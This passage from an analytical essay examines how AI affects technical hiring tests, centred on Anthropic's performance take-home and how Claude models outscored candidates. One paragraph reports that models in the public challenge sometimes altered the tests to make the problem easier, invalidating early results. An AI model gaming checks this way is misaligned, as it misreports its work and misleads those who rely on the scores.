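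That last observation is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of those engineers presumably passed a coding interview to be hired, so the comparison leaves out the people who did worst on it. Coding interviews could still screen out people who would fail at the job, even if they can't rank the people who passed.

### AI allowed, with only the result scored

The case for allowing AI is that candidates work as they would on the job, and employers don't have to investigate which parts AI wrote. In the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues, one hiring professional whose company will require AI tools at work said "it would be weird to forbid them during the interview process".

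The employer should supply the model. Otherwise scores may depend on who pays for a subscription, since the paid model did far better than the free one on the 2023 verbal test.

The objection is that anyone can score at least as well as the model. Suppose unaided scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and every candidate submits the better of their own answer and the model's.

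| Model's score alone | Candidates who submit the model's answer | Standard deviation of submitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| No model | None | 15 |
| 50 | 50% | 8.8 |
| 65 | 84% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 98% | 1.1 |

A very selective employer may not notice a problem at first. If the model scores 65, an employer who takes the top tenth still picks the same people, because the cut-off is about 69. Once the model scores 80, nearly everyone ties and the test can't identify the top tenth. Real candidates can also improve on a model's answer, which restores some of the spread in scores if the better candidates improve it more.

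### Directing and checking AI as the skill tested

A test can also examine how candidates work with a model. Codility's *AI coding assessments with the real Claude Code and Codex* describes a commercial test of this kind. Candidates use one of these coding assistants in an ordinary code editor, and the platform saves every prompt and reply. In some tasks, the assistant's output includes deliberate mistakes for the candidate to find. The report on each candidate quotes their prompts as evidence of skills such as giving the model the right context and checking its output.

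An interviewer can do something similar without special software. In *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, Demir (2026) suggests giving candidates a small codebase and asking them to add a feature with AI. The interviewer checks whether candidates clarify the requirements, read the model's changes and investigate failed tests, then changes a requirement and asks them to adapt the solution.

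In the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues, every hiring professional who rated the ability to critically evaluate AI output called it very or extremely important for entry-level engineers. Among those who assessed recent graduates, 59% saw a significant gap in this skill, 61% in debugging and 67% in code review. A test that gives candidates a flawed AI assistant can cover all three skills.

If an AI assistant makes ten suggestions and three contain planted mistakes, a candidate who rejects all ten catches every mistake without showing any judgement. The employer should therefore count the good suggestions that candidates reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

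Allowing one model doesn't remove the need for supervision either, because a candidate could secretly ask a second model to check the first one's work. The test can also disadvantage a good engineer whose current employer bans AI, or who plans on paper and writes few prompts.

A bigger objection is that skill at prompting may matter less as models improve. On the 2023 verbal test, the phrasing of the prompt mattered much less with the stronger model. The ability to recognise a bad design or a missing requirement seems likely to stay useful for longer, so a test should give it more weight than clever prompts.

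### Anthropic's take-home test

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), by Tristan Hume of Anthropic, is the most detailed account of an employer trying to keep a hiring test useful while letting candidates use AI. Hume is a lead on the team that makes Anthropic's software run faster on AI chips.

Anthropic normally asks candidates to do take-home tests without AI, but it explicitly allowed AI for one that Hume designed. Hume thought that a long problem would be hard for a model to solve completely, so candidates would still have to show their own skill. In November 2023, Anthropic was buying more chips than its engineers could keep up with. Hume invited applications on Twitter, received more promising ones than the company could interview, and spent two weeks designing the test. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

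Hume wanted the test to resemble the job without requiring specialist knowledge. It also had to offer many chances to do well, so that the result didn't depend on a single insight, and enough depth that even strong candidates wouldn't finish.

Candidates had four hours to speed up a program for an imaginary AI chip, which Hume simulated in Python. The score was the number of clock cycles the program took, and fewer was better. A tool displayed every instruction so that candidates could see where the chip was idle. The original version contained a bug that they had to fix first.

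The simulated chip can run several instructions in each cycle, but only if the program arranges them properly. According to an engineer's write-up, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), these include 12 ordinary calculations, 6 calculations on groups of eight numbers, and 2 loads from memory. Suppose each item of data needs two loads and then an addition. At one instruction per cycle, four items take 12 cycles. They take 5 if the program does both loads at once and adds up one item while loading the next.

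The task was to follow many paths through a tree of stored values at once. Hume avoided a problem from deep learning, the technique behind models such as Claude, because most performance engineers had not worked on it and could learn it on the job.

### Claude beats the first two versions

The test worked well at first. One early candidate scored far above everyone else, joined in February 2024 and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best performers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and the test gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them.

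By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have got a better score by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As in the second row of the table above, the test could still identify the best people. Then Hume tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human's four-hour result.

For the second version, Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the new starting point. Hume also added features to the chip and removed the part about dividing work between processor cores, which Claude had already solved. The new time limit was two hours, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule and delayed hiring by weeks.

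This version of the test lasted several months before an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. Claude then stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip couldn't fetch data from memory any faster. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best two-hour result by a person, who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

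The published version of the task gives an idea of this limit. According to Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, it has 256 items and 16 rounds. That makes 4,096 lookups in the tree, which would take 2,048 cycles at two loads per cycle if each lookup needed its own load. But the levels near the top of the tree have only a few different values, so a program can load those once and reuse them.

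### The failed replacement and the puzzles

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people at Anthropic still did valuable work alongside AI and ought to be able to show it in a test. Others suggested requiring candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin. Hume worried that candidates spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, by which time Claude is far ahead, so their best strategy might be to sit back and watch it work.

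Hume first tried a different realistic problem, based on difficult past work that involved rearranging data on a chip without causing memory conflicts. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty altogether with an approach that Hume hadn't thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule that approach out, and Claude then found the best solution only after Hume gave it more time to think. Engineers working on many kinds of chip have struggled with this problem, so Claude had probably learned from many examples in its training data.

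For the next test, Hume gave up realism and took the idea from Zachtronics games, in which players program imaginary machines with very few instructions. Candidates try to solve several such puzzles, using as few instructions as possible in each. Opus 4.5 failed the one puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues confirmed that people less familiar with the problems could still outperform the model. Candidates get no debugging tools, so they have to decide whether to build some, perhaps with a model's help.

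Hume was "reasonably happy" with the result, but regretted losing the realism of the original and thought realism "may be a luxury we no longer have". The team's engineers now spend more of their time on difficult debugging, system design and checking that systems work correctly. Hume finds those skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

A realistic task in a hiring test is easier for a model because it resembles work that many people have already done and written about. An unfamiliar puzzle may stay hard for models for longer, but it might mostly measure skill at puzzles.

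### Cycle counts before and after January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a version of the original test that anyone can try without a time limit. It starts from the beginning, like the first version, but uses the second version's single-core chip. Hume gave these results, most of them from a "harness", software that keeps a model working on a problem for hours.

| Model | Working time | Cycles |
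|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, in the harness | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | Not given | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in the harness | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the harness | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in the harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an improved harness | Many hours | 1,363 |

The unimproved program takes 147,734 cycles. The best human result in two hours was about 1,790 cycles, which Claude Opus 4.5 matched in an ordinary session. With unlimited time, the best human solution was substantially faster than any of Claude's, but Anthropic has not published that score.

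Others soon beat the results in the table. The engineer whose write-up describes the chip reached 1,218 cycles in February. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1,350, and four agents that shared their notes reached 1,103. Paradigm, an investment firm that hosts a public leaderboard for the test, lists 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 after a single four-hour run. Four hours was the time limit of Anthropic's original test, and the result is 44% lower than the best human score in two hours.

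The result of 999 comes from one run, and Paradigm warns that repeat attempts may give different results. The test had also been public for months by then, so newer models may have seen solutions in training. Even so, a candidate today could get a similar result from the same model, which makes the original test useless for ranking people who are allowed to use that model.

Anthropic does not seem to have said whether Claude still fails the puzzles, and Hume tried them on Opus 4.5, which is now several versions old.

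In the public challenge, models sometimes altered the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic (2026) warns in its instructions that every solution under 1,300 cycles from the first day was invalid for this reason. An employer should therefore run submissions against its own clean copy of the tests. Paradigm does this with nine random sets of inputs and counts the worst result. A candidate who submits a solution with altered tests either didn't check the model's work or didn't mind the cheating.

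### What one company's account can establish

Hume's account of how quickly a good test can fail is convincing because Hume ran each new model under the same time limits as candidates and compared the results with those of many real applicants. Outsiders can also use the published test to check what models can do, which is useful because Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from stories about its capabilities.

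The evidence that the test predicted job performance is much weaker. Hume says it "proved predictive", but supports this with the story of one outstanding hire. Hume reports no correlation between scores and later performance, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

Hume also says that puzzle scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but again gives no figure. Employers can already see past work on a CV, so the puzzles are useful only if they also distinguish between people with similar records. One of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate so far, which is encouraging but only a single case.

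Few employers could copy the whole approach. Anthropic could try its test on unreleased models, while other companies find out what a new model can do at the same time as their applicants. Anthropic also had an expert who enjoyed designing puzzles.

### How other employers have responded

Employers differ widely on whether candidates may use AI. Demir cites a 2026 survey by the interview platform CoderPad in which 34% of hiring leaders said they don't allow it in interviews and assessments. Other employers have designed interviews in which candidates use AI. According to Demir, DoorDash runs a 60-minute session in which engineers work with AI while interviewers assess their debugging, judgement and checking of the results. Canva publishes its criteria for working with AI and taking responsibility for the code. Demir also cites a May 2026 Business Insider report that Google planned a pilot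 for some junior and mid-level US jobs. Candidates would use its Gemini model in a round about understanding code, and interviewers would assess their prompts, checking and debugging.

These examples show that large employers take AI-permitted interviews seriously, but not that such interviews select better engineers. Demir supports these interviews but says it is unknown whether they predict long-term performance better.

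The survey of 24 hiring professionals by Mahmoud and colleagues gives a rough idea of what interviewers have changed. Fourteen had new criteria for judging candidates. The most common change was to watch candidates use AI on realistic tasks, such as fixing a bug in existing code. Others asked fewer routine coding questions and more questions about system design. Three-quarters of respondents said AI made it harder to assess candidates' true proficiency.

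The 27% mentioned earlier who were confident that their interviews identify genuine skill are only about six people, so the exact percentage means little, and their confidence does not show that they are right. Educators in the same study had gone further, with 84% introducing or increasing oral exams and interviews and 66% introducing or increasing supervised work in class.

Romaniuk's study of interviews and engineers' work suggests that the topics of coding interviews are not the main problem. Of 945 practice questions from public sources, 80.5% tested knowledge that engineers would use routinely or frequently. But there is no evidence that a second person checked these ratings, and a question relevant to the job can still be easy for an AI model to answer.

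Romaniuk proposes testing candidates on tasks they would soon have to do in the job, with their normal tools, and ending the tests once the employer has enough evidence to decide. This would probably make hiring shorter and more relevant. But the proposal is untested, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a model may do such tasks as well as the candidates can.

### Checking a new test

Before using a new test, an employer needs to compare the results of models alone, people alone and people working with models. It can start by running several models on the test, as with ability tests. The results depend heavily on how the employer runs the models. On Anthropic's published test, Opus 4.6 scored 2,740 cycles with an existing search method and 1,103 with a four-agent system built by Qu and colleagues. The trial should therefore use the full time limit and include some hints, since Opus 4.5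 got past the point where it had stopped after a hint about the possible score.

An employer can test the effect of AI on its hiring tasks by using staff in place of candidates. It needs two tasks of similar difficulty and volunteers with different levels of skill. Each volunteer does one task alone and the other with an AI model. Half the volunteers work alone first, and the other half use the model first. Within each group, half do the two tasks in reverse order. The average scores matter less than whether stronger engineers still score higher than weaker ones when they use the model.

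| Result of the trial | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The model alone scores low, and stronger staff still do better when everyone uses it | The test can probably allow AI for now |
| Everyone who uses the model scores about the same as the model alone | The test mostly measures the model |
| Staff rank in the same order with and without the model | Both versions measure much the same skill |
| Staff rank in a different order with the model | The two versions measure different things, or luck plays a large part |

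Some of the remaining spread in scores will be luck, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for people using a model and 4 points for repeated runs of the model alone. If luck adds the same variance in both cases, it accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the variance in people's scores. Longer tests with several separate tasks reduce the effect of luck, which is one advantage of Hume's puzzles.

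A test may separate candidates by something that doesn't matter in the job. To find out, the employer has to compare scores with later performance, preferably as rated by managers who don't know the scores. The employer needs about 85 hires for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, at which scores account for 9% of the variation in performance.

Even that assumes the hires are typical of all applicants. Employers normally hire people with high scores, which narrows the range of scores among hires and weakens the observed correlation. The table shows what happens to a correlation of 0.3 if scores and performance follow bell curves and the employer hires on the score alone.

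| Who gets hired | Correlation among those hired | Hires needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of applicants | 0.30 | 85 |
| The top half | 0.19 | About 225 |
| The top tenth | 0.13 | About 475 |

Even with careful records, Anthropic's dozens of hires would probably have been too few to measure a correlation of this size. Statisticians can estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those hired, but it is easy to overcorrect. Romaniuk cites research that found older studies of hiring methods systematically did so, so an employer should look at the uncorrected figure too.

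The other obstacle is time, because a company that hires 20 engineers a year needs more than four years to hire 85, while the second version of Anthropic's test lasted several months. A testing company that gives the same test for many employers could collect the data much faster. Codility is such a company, but its description of its AI-assisted tests gives no correlation with job performance, and neither do Hume's account, the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues or Romaniuk's study.

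A smaller employer can get a rough answer sooner by giving the test to its current engineers and comparing their scores with their existing performance ratings. These engineers are also a selected group, and they may not try as hard as someone who wants a job. But if the engineers everyone relies on score no better than the rest, the employer has good reason to doubt the test before using it to reject anyone.
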